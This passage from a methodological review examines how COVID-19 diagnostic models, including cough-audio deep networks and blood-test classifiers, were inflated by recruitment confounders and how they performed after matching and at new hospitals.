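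The way the team chose healthy people created a confounder. To be fairly sure they were uninfected, the team included only people who had never smoked, had no symptoms and came from one of nine countries with few cases at the time, such as Greece, Tunisia and Vietnam. The infected group did not have to meet these conditions. A model could therefore score well by recognising a smoker's cough, or perhaps the country a recording came from, rather than the infection.

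### MIT: a deep network with near-perfect scores

In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) trained a network to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, and it was right 86% of the time. This makes it more plausible that a network could recognise a person's country from a cough.

That network was one part of their COVID-19 model, which joined three 50-layer convolutional networks. Of the other two, one had first learned to recognise the word "them" in audiobooks, and the other had learned to recognise emotions in actors' voices. The team then trained the model on recordings from 4,256 people and tested it on another 1,064. Among people who reported an official test, it had a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 94.2% and an AUROC of 0.97. It detected 100% of infected people without symptoms, at a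 specificity of 83.2%. The team proposed it for daily screening of students, workers and the public.

The recordings came from volunteers who visited a website in April and May 2020. They entered their own diagnosis and whether it came from an official test, a doctor or their own judgement. The team used all 2,660 infected volunteers and a random selection of as many others. They didn't balance the groups by age, sex or country, because they wanted the sample to reflect who would volunteer to use such a tool. The part of the model that had learned to separate English from Spanish speakers contributed more than either of the other two parts. It may have picked up something about the airways, as the team believed, but it could also have helped by recognising where people came from, if infection was more common among volunteers from some countries. The test patients came from the same website,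 so the results could not show which explanation was right.

The Cambridge group moved to deep learning when they had more data. In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned VGGish on recordings from 800 English-speaking people, with age and sex balanced between infected and uninfected. The model's AUROC on 200 other people was 0.71, lower than the 0.80 from logistic regression in 2020, although the training data covered more people.

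The researchers then deliberately introduced flaws, which raised the AUROC to as high as 0.90 in some versions. In one version, recordings from the same person could appear in both the training and test data. In another, 85% of the uninfected people were women. The resulting model correctly identified 93% of uninfected women but only 23% of infected women, because it had learned to associate female voices with being uninfected.

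Han and colleagues did not balance symptoms between the two groups, and 84% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of uninfected people. The model seems to have relied on this difference, because it correctly classified 85% of uninfected people without symptoms but only 56% of those with them.

### How recruitment linked symptoms to infection

The UK government's study was large enough to examine this problem properly. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, collected recordings from 67,842 people between March 2021 and March 2022, of whom 23,514 had a positive PCR test. The test results came from official records rather than self-reports. Each person read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, and coughed once and then three times in a row.

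Participants came from NHS Test and Trace, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms, and from REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of people in England, most of whom felt well. Most infected participants came from Test and Trace, and most uninfected ones came from REACT. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later calculated in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* that the recruitment programme alone predicted infection with an AUROC of 0.997 in one of the study's training sets.

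Recruiting people this way exaggerates the link between symptoms and infection. COVID-19 causes coughs, but many infected people have no symptoms and many people with a cough have something else. Among the participants, 96% of infected people had symptoms, compared with about 65% of infected people in the general population. For uninfected people, the shares were 27% and 20%. The table compares the participants with an illustrative general population in which 2% are infected, and with the matched test set described below. The last row is the score of a model whose only input is whether a person has any symptoms.

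| | Participants | General population | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 33.4% | 1.3% | 46.5% |
| Infected, no symptoms | 1.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 17.5% | 19.6% | 46.5% |
| Uninfected, no symptoms | 47.8% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| AUROC from symptoms alone | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The study's best audio model had an AUROC of 0.846 when tested on a random selection of participants, but predicting COVID-19 from whether each person felt ill would have worked just as well.

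### Matching

Matching breaks the link by making the infected and uninfected groups alike in everything the researchers measured and suspected. For the test set, Coppock and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. They sorted participants into groups with the same recruitment programme, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six yes-or-no questions. The questions covered cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether the person had any symptom at all.
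2. In each group they counted the infected and uninfected people and kept equal numbers of both, choosing at random from the larger side. If a group had 40 infected and 25 uninfected people, they kept 25 of each.
3. They combined the groups.

Matching left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, compared with 11,121 people in the standard test set. A cough is equally common in both matched groups, so detecting one does not help a model tell them apart. Any remaining success must come from another sound caused by the disease or from a difference that the researchers did not measure.

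COVID-19 does cause coughs, so matching could be said to throw away legitimate evidence. Coppock and colleagues answer that people already know whether they have a cough and can tick a box. A recording is therefore worth making only if it adds something people cannot report, or if they might lie or a device is listening passively.

### Classical and deep models before and after

The team trained three models. The classical baseline was a support vector machine with a flat boundary, using 6,373 hand-designed features. The deep models were a 50-layer convolutional network and a transformer that had already trained on more than two million unlabelled sound clips. These are the AUROCs for the spoken sentence, which gave better results than coughs or breaths:

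| Model | Random split | Standard test set | Later participants | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.796 | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.596 |
| Convolutional network | 0.834 | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.623 |
| Transformer | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.619 |

Each model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over random guessing between the first column and the last. The transformer's fall from 0.846 to 0.619 slightly overstates the effect of matching, because the random-split model trained on more people (57,665 versus 25,897). The standard and matched columns use the same training data, and between them the transformer's score fell from 0.800 to 0.619.

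Hand-designed features therefore gave no protection against shortcuts. The studies of chest images did not show how much a classical model's performance would drop once a shortcut stopped working, and here it dropped about as much as that of the deep models. Deep learning kept a small advantage after matching, down from 0.050 to about 0.025, and the support vector machine's 0.596 lies within the transformer's confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.644.

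The problem was hard to spot, as the middle columns show. The standard test set held out particular regions, ethnic groups and first languages, and the later one included only participants who joined after 29 November 2021. Developers often use such tests to show that a model works on new people. The transformer still scored at least 0.80 on both because these participants were recruited through the same two programmes.

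Bao's team in 2020 and the Cambridge team had both expected deep learning to become worthwhile once they had enough data. Few COVID-19 studies had more data than the UK study. Its transformer scored 0.635 on the matched test set after training on 5,198 matched people, and 0.619 after training on 25,897 unmatched people. On matched participants from the later period, the scores were 0.604 and 0.621 respectively. Training on five times as many people made no consistent difference, because a larger sample recruited in the same way contains the same link between symptoms and infection.

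The AUROC of about 0.62 that remains after matching may not reflect the effect of COVID-19 on the voice either. The team did not match on fever, fatigue or headache separately, and someone with a fever may well sound tired. In an exploratory test, they replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should remove any sound peculiar to the disease. The support vector machine's score fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the chance level of 0.50, which suggests that unmeasured confounders explain part of the signal. The team called these results inconclusive.

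### Against a list of symptoms

Matching shows whether a model detects anything beyond symptoms, but not how useful the model would be. To measure usefulness, Coppock and colleagues assembled a test set resembling the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. They compared the transformer with a random forest on its default settings. Much like the Israeli questionnaire model, the forest used a short list of self-reported symptoms and facts such as age and smoking.

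| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio (transformer) | 0.733 | 0.717–0.748 |
| Symptoms (random forest) | 0.757 | 0.743–0.771 |
| Both (random forest) | 0.787 | 0.772–0.801 |

A classical model given a dozen questionnaire answers did slightly better than a deep network given a recording. The ranking was the same whether 10% or 30% of uninfected people had symptoms. It was also the same on the Cambridge group's own 200 test participants, where a model using symptoms scored 0.81 and the two deep networks scored 0.68 and 0.66 on coughs. However, the comparison may have unfairly favored the questionnaire. People could submit recordings up to ten days after their test result, so some already knew whether they were infected when they listed their symptoms.

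Audio did add 0.03 to the questionnaire's score. To judge whether that was worth having, the team estimated how many infections each test would prevent. If a false negative does no extra harm, the formula is

benefit per test = p × sensitivity × (R − ε) − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × ε

where:

- p is the share of people tested who are infected.
- R is the number of people an infected person would infect without isolating.
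- ε is the cost of isolating one person, expressed as a number of infections.

The symptoms-only model has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80% in the general population. If 2% of people are infected, R is 1, and ε, the burden of isolating someone, is 0.02, the model's benefit is 0.0127 − 0.0039 = 0.0088, or about nine infections prevented per 1,000 tests. If the burden is ten times larger, the result is 0.0104 − 0.0392 = −0.0288, so it would be better not to act on the test. Across the values the team tried, adding audio to the symptoms was sometimes better and sometimes worse than using symptoms alone.

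### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Some later researchers ignored the warning. In *SympCoughNet*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a deep network on the UK recordings without matching and gave it participants' symptoms as well. It reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.813 from coughs alone. But the way participants were recruited affected both the symptoms and the recordings, so neither figure is good evidence of how well the network would perform in the general population. When the team tested the combined model only on people who had lost their sense of taste, the AUROC was 0.637.

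de Brito, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, tested four pretrained deep networks on two public collections of coughs, Coswara from India and COUGHVID from Switzerland. They balanced infected and healthy people by age and gender, which left 1,219 and 2,160 recordings. Within a collection, the best AUROCs were 0.82 on Coswara and 0.63 on COUGHVID. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. One network, trained on COUGHVID, flagged three of the 258 Coswara recordings in the test, and none of the three people was infected.

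They attributed the high scores in earlier work to demographic differences and their own low scores to small datasets, but both explanations are incomplete. Balancing age and gender lowered their best network's AUROC by only 0.03 on each collection. They did not balance symptoms, and they left out uninfected people who were ill, so their networks could still learn to distinguish sick people from healthy ones. The UK team had at least ten times as many people and still scored only about 0.62 after matching. Hand-designed features did not solve the problem either. De Brito and colleagues cite a tree-based model by Islam and colleagues that used extensive feature selection and scored 0.92 and 0.93 within the two collections, but 0.53 and 0.57 across them.

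The closest repeat of the UK test is by He and colleagues (October 2026). They took three other pretrained audio networks, two built for health sounds, and trained simple classifiers on their outputs. On the matched UK test set, the AUROCs were 0.538, 0.542 and 0.577, about the same as Coppock's models had scored on coughs. The highest came from a network whose pretraining had included the UK training recordings.

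They also tried a popular way to improve such networks, training them to pair each recording with a written profile of the person's symptoms, age and sex. To test whether correct pairing mattered, they trained a second version with each recording paired with the profile of someone else of the same sex and infection status. Correct profiles made the networks slightly better at finding the right person's profile. In detecting infection among matched participants, the two versions differed by −0.0003, 0.0009 and 0.013, and all three confidence intervals included zero. Correct profiles did not reliably improve disease detection on three other collections either, one of them for tuberculosis.

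## Whether classical models proved more reliable across hospitals

The earlier studies each tested a handful of models, often on patients who were easier to classify than those a hospital would see. Wynants and colleagues assessed hundreds of COVID-19 models using the same checklist, which makes their ratings the broadest evidence on reliability. They did not group the models by method, so their ratings allow only an indirect comparison of classical machine learning and deep learning.

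### Ratings for 232 models, then for 606

The ratings for diagnostic models come from the third update of the review by Wynants and colleagues, which covers studies up to 1 July 2020. They rated 226 of its 232 models at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk. Of the 118 diagnostic models, 33 detected infection from data such as symptoms and blood tests, ten graded severity, and 75 used images. Other reviewers' counts suggest that the 33 detection models were mostly classical and the imaging models mostly deep learning.

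| | 33 models, mostly tabular data | 75 imaging models |
|---|---|---|
| Reported AUROC | 0.65 to 0.99 | 0.70 to more than 0.99 |
| Models with a calibration plot | 7 | 1 |
| Source of patients | Inappropriate in 30% | Inappropriate or unclear in 73% |
| Comparison patients | Unrepresentative in 24% | Unclear in 52% whether they were representative |

The imaging studies look worse than the tabular studies in large part because of poor reporting. The reviewers often could not tell where an imaging study's patients came from, whereas they could see that about a quarter of the tabular studies had used unsuitable patients. Testing on outside patients did not establish reliability for either group. Of 70 external validations, the reviewers rated 67 at high risk of bias and three at unclear risk, and only 21% included the recommended minimum of 100 patients with the outcome.

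The reviewers judged one diagnostic model better than the rest, a logistic regression by Jehi and colleagues. Its developers built it with data from 11,672 American patients, 818 of them infected, and tested it on 2,295 later patients at other centres, where the AUROC was 0.84 (0.82 to 0.86). The reviewers still advised against using it, because the online calculator, the printed chart and the published equation did not agree. They could notice this only because the team had published an equation, as was done for 30 of the 208 new models.

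In the final version of the review, which includes studies up to February 2021, Wynants and colleagues rated only prognostic models, which predict outcomes such as death or intensive care. They examined 381 new models and 225 tests of existing ones, and rated 545 of the 606 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too few patients, in 67% of cases. The typical new model was developed with data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome.

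Among the 29 at low risk of bias, the C index, which is equivalent to the AUROC here, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 for new models and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. The two ranges describe largely different models, so the gap between them does not measure how much a good model's performance drops in a new setting. Four of the seven new models, the QCovid models, predict risk across the whole British population, where differences in age alone make it easy to rank people. All 22 external validations came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre.

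The seven new models all use regression or a point score, which is some evidence for simple methods. But nobody can say whether regression models passed more often than other kinds without knowing how many of them failed.

Simplicity did not guarantee stable results either. CURB-65 is a five-item pneumonia score that doctors used long before the pandemic, so it cannot have overfitted COVID-19 data. Yet five studies of COVID-19 patients reported C indexes of 0.58, 0.74, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88 for it. The studies differed in their patients and in the outcome they predicted, and one had only 36 patients with the outcome.

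### The Milan blood-count models at two other hospitals

In *External validation of Machine Learning models for COVID-19 detection*, the group that built the Milan random forest ran one of the more detailed tests of classical models at new sites. They trained six models on 1,736 emergency patients from two Milan hospitals, 816 of them infected. The 21 features were a complete blood count, age, sex and whether staff had recorded symptoms that suggested COVID-19. They then tested the models at hospitals in Desio (163 infected, 174 uninfected) and Bergamo (104 infected, 145 uninfected).

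| Method | Desio: AUROC | Desio: sensitivity / specificity | Bergamo: AUROC | Bergamo: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.97 | 91% / 89% | 0.98 | 84% / 99% |
| Logistic regression | 0.97 | 92% / 91% | 0.96 | 89% / 94% |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 93% / 89% | 0.92 | 70% / 98% |
| Combination of the other five | 0.95 | 92% / 73% | 0.94 | 73% / 92% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.95 | 92% / 83% | 0.91 | 74% / 93% |
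| Naive Bayes | 0.94 | 93% / 70% | 0.93 | 76% / 89% |

(Nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar training patients. Naive Bayes combines the features as if each were independent of the others.)

The support vector machine had the highest average AUROC, 0.975, and the most accurate probabilities. Logistic regression's average was only 0.01 lower, and its sensitivity and specificity changed least between the two hospitals. The random forest had the same AUROC as both at Desio but missed 30% of infections at Bergamo, about 20 more patients than logistic regression did. The team tested no neural network, so the results compare classical methods only with one another.

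The scores are also surprisingly high. The models averaged 0.95 at the new hospitals, up from 0.85 in cross-validation on the Milan patients, though models rarely do better on patients from new hospitals. The likely reason is that the uninfected patients at Desio and Bergamo were from 2019, which makes the test easier, as it did in Oxford.

The symptom field may have helped too. At Desio it was blank for 52% of patients, the same share as were uninfected, and every recorded answer was "yes". At Bergamo about 117 patients had an answer, roughly 105 of them "yes", and 104 patients were infected. We would expect these counts if staff had filled in the field almost only for infected patients. The software replaced each blank with a value estimated from similar patients, so infected patients would have had a recorded "yes" and uninfected patients an estimated answer.

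Results from further away support this suspicion. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Being External*, tested a blood-count model from the same group on eight outside datasets from three continents and reported an average AUROC of 0.84. Safdari, Keshav and colleagues (2025), in *The external validity of machine learning-based prediction scores from hematological parameters*, reported that the model detected 85 to 91% of infections in the three Italian datasets but only 29 to 37% in the three Brazilian ones. The lack of a symptom field in the Brazilian records is only one possible cause, because those records also came from different or unknown blood analysers.

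Safdari and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on four blood values from Milan patients. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out patients from the same source but 0.69 in Brazil, where it wrongly flagged more than half of the uninfected patients. A second model, trained and tested in Brazil, reached 0.86. The researchers took this as a sign that a model should be trained on the population it will serve. But the second model also used 14 blood values and seven times as many patients. The Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo contributed to both Brazilian datasets over overlapping dates, so some test patients may also have been in the training data.

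### Six methods on the same later patients

The fairest comparison of the two families on blood tests comes from one hospital in Linz, Austria. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, tuned a neural network and five classical methods on the same records, which included 1,037 infected cases and about 79,000 uninfected ones, most of them from 2019. They scored the models in three ways:

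1. On a random fifth of all patients, including those from 2019.
2. On a random fifth of the patients who took a swab test in 2020.
3. On everyone tested in November and December 2020, after training only on earlier patients.

| Method | All patients, random | 2020 patients, random | November and December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.963 | 0.917 | 0.814 |
| Random forest | 0.965 | 0.914 | 0.796 |
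| Neural network | 0.957 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Support vector machine | 0.961 | 0.905 | 0.776 |
| Logistic regression | 0.960 | 0.888 | 0.773 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.721 |

All six models' scores fell by between 0.15 and 0.19 from the first column to the last. XGBoost's fell least and logistic regression's fell most, with the neural network's in between, so classical models as a group were not more reliable in this test. The choice of test patients mattered several times more than the choice of method, as it had in Oxford. However, the later patients came from the same hospital, so the study did not test how well the models would work at other hospitals.

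Roland and colleagues attribute the drops to domain shift, meaning that the patients a model is tested on differ from those it was trained on. This probably explains the first drop, but the second has another possible cause. The random splits left about 620 infected cases for training. Only 291 infected cases came before November, and the team used a fifth of those for tuning, which left roughly 230 to train a model with 200 inputs (100 features, plus a marker for each showing whether it was missing). Overfitting therefore likely caused some of the drop in the last column. The team could have separated the two causes by training on 230 randomly chosen infected cases and testing on a random sample from the same months.

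Their remedy was to retrain often and give recent patients more weight. They point out that random forests and XGBoost are easy to retrain on limited hardware. This is a better reason than developers usually gave for choosing models that need little computing power to train, though it also applies to a small neural network.

### Logistic regression against everything else

Before the pandemic, researchers were already debating whether newer methods beat logistic regression. In 2019 Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues published *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, which covered 71 studies. They counted methods such as decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks as machine learning, so the review compared logistic regression with other classical methods as well as with neural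 networks.

In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was zero. In the 137 at high risk, machine learning did better, by the equivalent of raising an AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.85. Some of these comparisons were weak because, for example, a team had tested one method more leniently than the other.

The COVID-19 studies since then have mostly found a small lead for boosted trees. XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.010 on Oxford's final feature set. In Linz the lead was 0.003 on the random split, 0.029 on swab-tested patients and 0.041 on the later ones. At Desio and Bergamo, logistic regression matched or beat four of the five other methods. Safdari and colleagues found XGBoost the best of seven classical methods in every internal test, but they describe giving extra weight to the rarer infected patients only for XGBoost, so the other six may have been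 at a disadvantage.

### What changes at a new hospital

The simplest change is in the share of patients who are infected. In Linz, 4.5% of the cases tested from March to October 2020 were positive, compared with 30% in November and December. A model that learned its probabilities in the first period will give figures that are far too low in the second. If infected and uninfected patients otherwise look the same as before, the correction is

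new odds = old odds × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the old share of infected patients, p₂ is the new share, and the odds are the probability of infection divided by the probability of no infection.

With p₁ = 0.045 and p₂ = 0.30, the multiplier is about 9. If the model gives a patient a 20% risk, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of about 2.25, or a 69% risk. A doctor who saw the uncorrected 20% might send that patient to an ordinary ward. The AUROC would not reveal the problem, because the ranking of patients does not change. Adding about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, to the intercept corrects a logistic regression. The same correction works on the output of a neural network or XGBoost if its probabilities were accurate to begin with.

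Laboratory equipment can also change the ranking, because it shifts some inputs and not others. The New Delhi hospitals had this problem with LDH. Blood analysers may explain part of the gap between Italy and Brazil. San Raffaele, Desio and Bergamo all used Sysmex machines, but nobody recorded which machines produced the Brazilian data.

Wynants and colleagues expected new variants, vaccination and waning immunity to affect mainly the predicted risks and to do less harm to the ranking of patients. That is reasonable for a model that relies on age and existing illness, but less certain for one that relies on blood tests. If vaccinated patients have a milder inflammatory response, the blood values of infected and uninfected patients would be more alike, and the ranking would get worse too. The Milan, Linz and Brazilian studies cannot show how large this effect would be, because their patients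 came to hospital in 2020 or earlier, before mass vaccination.

A hospital can repair some of this damage with its own data. Yang and colleagues took small neural networks trained at each of the four English hospital groups and used them at the other three. They set the thresholds to catch 85% of infections. This table gives the average sensitivity of the borrowed networks at each group:

| Hospital group | Unchanged | New threshold from local data | Further training on local data |
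|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Neural networks used unchanged at other hospitals ranked patients well, with average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.915, but missed up to a third of infections. The Oxford team's XGBoost models showed the same pattern, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. Resetting the decision threshold restored most of the lost sensitivity, and any hospital can do this with either type of model.

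Further training raised the AUROC by 0.02 at most. Yang and colleagues note that tree-based methods such as XGBoost usually cannot be trained further, because they need the whole dataset at once. Deep learning therefore has a practical advantage at a new site, although a small one on these data.

Models may even predict better when trained on local data than on a larger mixed dataset. *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions* compared eight ways of choosing training data for boosted-tree models, using 8,477 COVID-19 patients in 18 Brazilian hospitals. Training on a hospital's own patients gave the best predictions at 11 of the 18, and adding patients from other regions made predictions slightly worse. Models trained at another hospital were acceptable, which would help early in an epidemic, when a hospital has few cases of its own. The models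 predicted death, so these results may not carry over to diagnosis.

### Models that reached patients

Wynants and colleagues found that 42% of the 381 new prognostic models came as a tool doctors could use, such as a web calculator, chart or point score. They recommended against using the models routinely before further validation, because most had a high or unclear risk of bias. They also came across hospitals already using models that had no published study, so counts based on published papers understate real use.

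The clearest case of large-scale use was QCovid, a prognostic regression model. In February 2021 the British government used it to add up to 1.7 million people in England to the list of those it advised to shield at home. Researchers had already tested the model on patients outside its training data, found that it underestimated the danger for people at high risk, and recalibrated it to correct this. Those tests measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether people who received the advice were less likely to die.

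There is less evidence for diagnostic tools. The Milan group put its blood-count models online, and by October 2021 people had used the site more than 1,300 times. The group did not report who used it, whether the predictions were right or what anyone did with them. COVID-Net's role in the hospitals it reached is unclear, and the Oxford team withheld its predictions from doctors, so none of the three projects shows whether a diagnostic tool improved patients' care.

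### One checklist for both families

Wynants and colleagues used PROBAST, a 2019 checklist that covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. It suited regression models better than deep networks, whose internal features have no definitions to check. They therefore marked every imaging model as unclear on predictors, though they say a better mark would not have changed any overall rating.

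In 2025 Moons and colleagues replaced the checklist with PROBAST+AI, which reviewers can apply to both regression models and deep networks. It keeps the four areas but assesses development and evaluation separately, with 16 questions on how well a team developed a model and 18 on the risk of bias in its evaluation. A model developed on too few patients can therefore get a poor mark for development and still have a trustworthy external validation, if other researchers later test it properly on enough suitable patients.

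A reviewer using the evaluation questions would ask whether the uninfected patients from 2019 in the Desio and Bergamo tests represent the people a doctor would want to test in a pandemic. The answer would be the same if the model had been a neural network.
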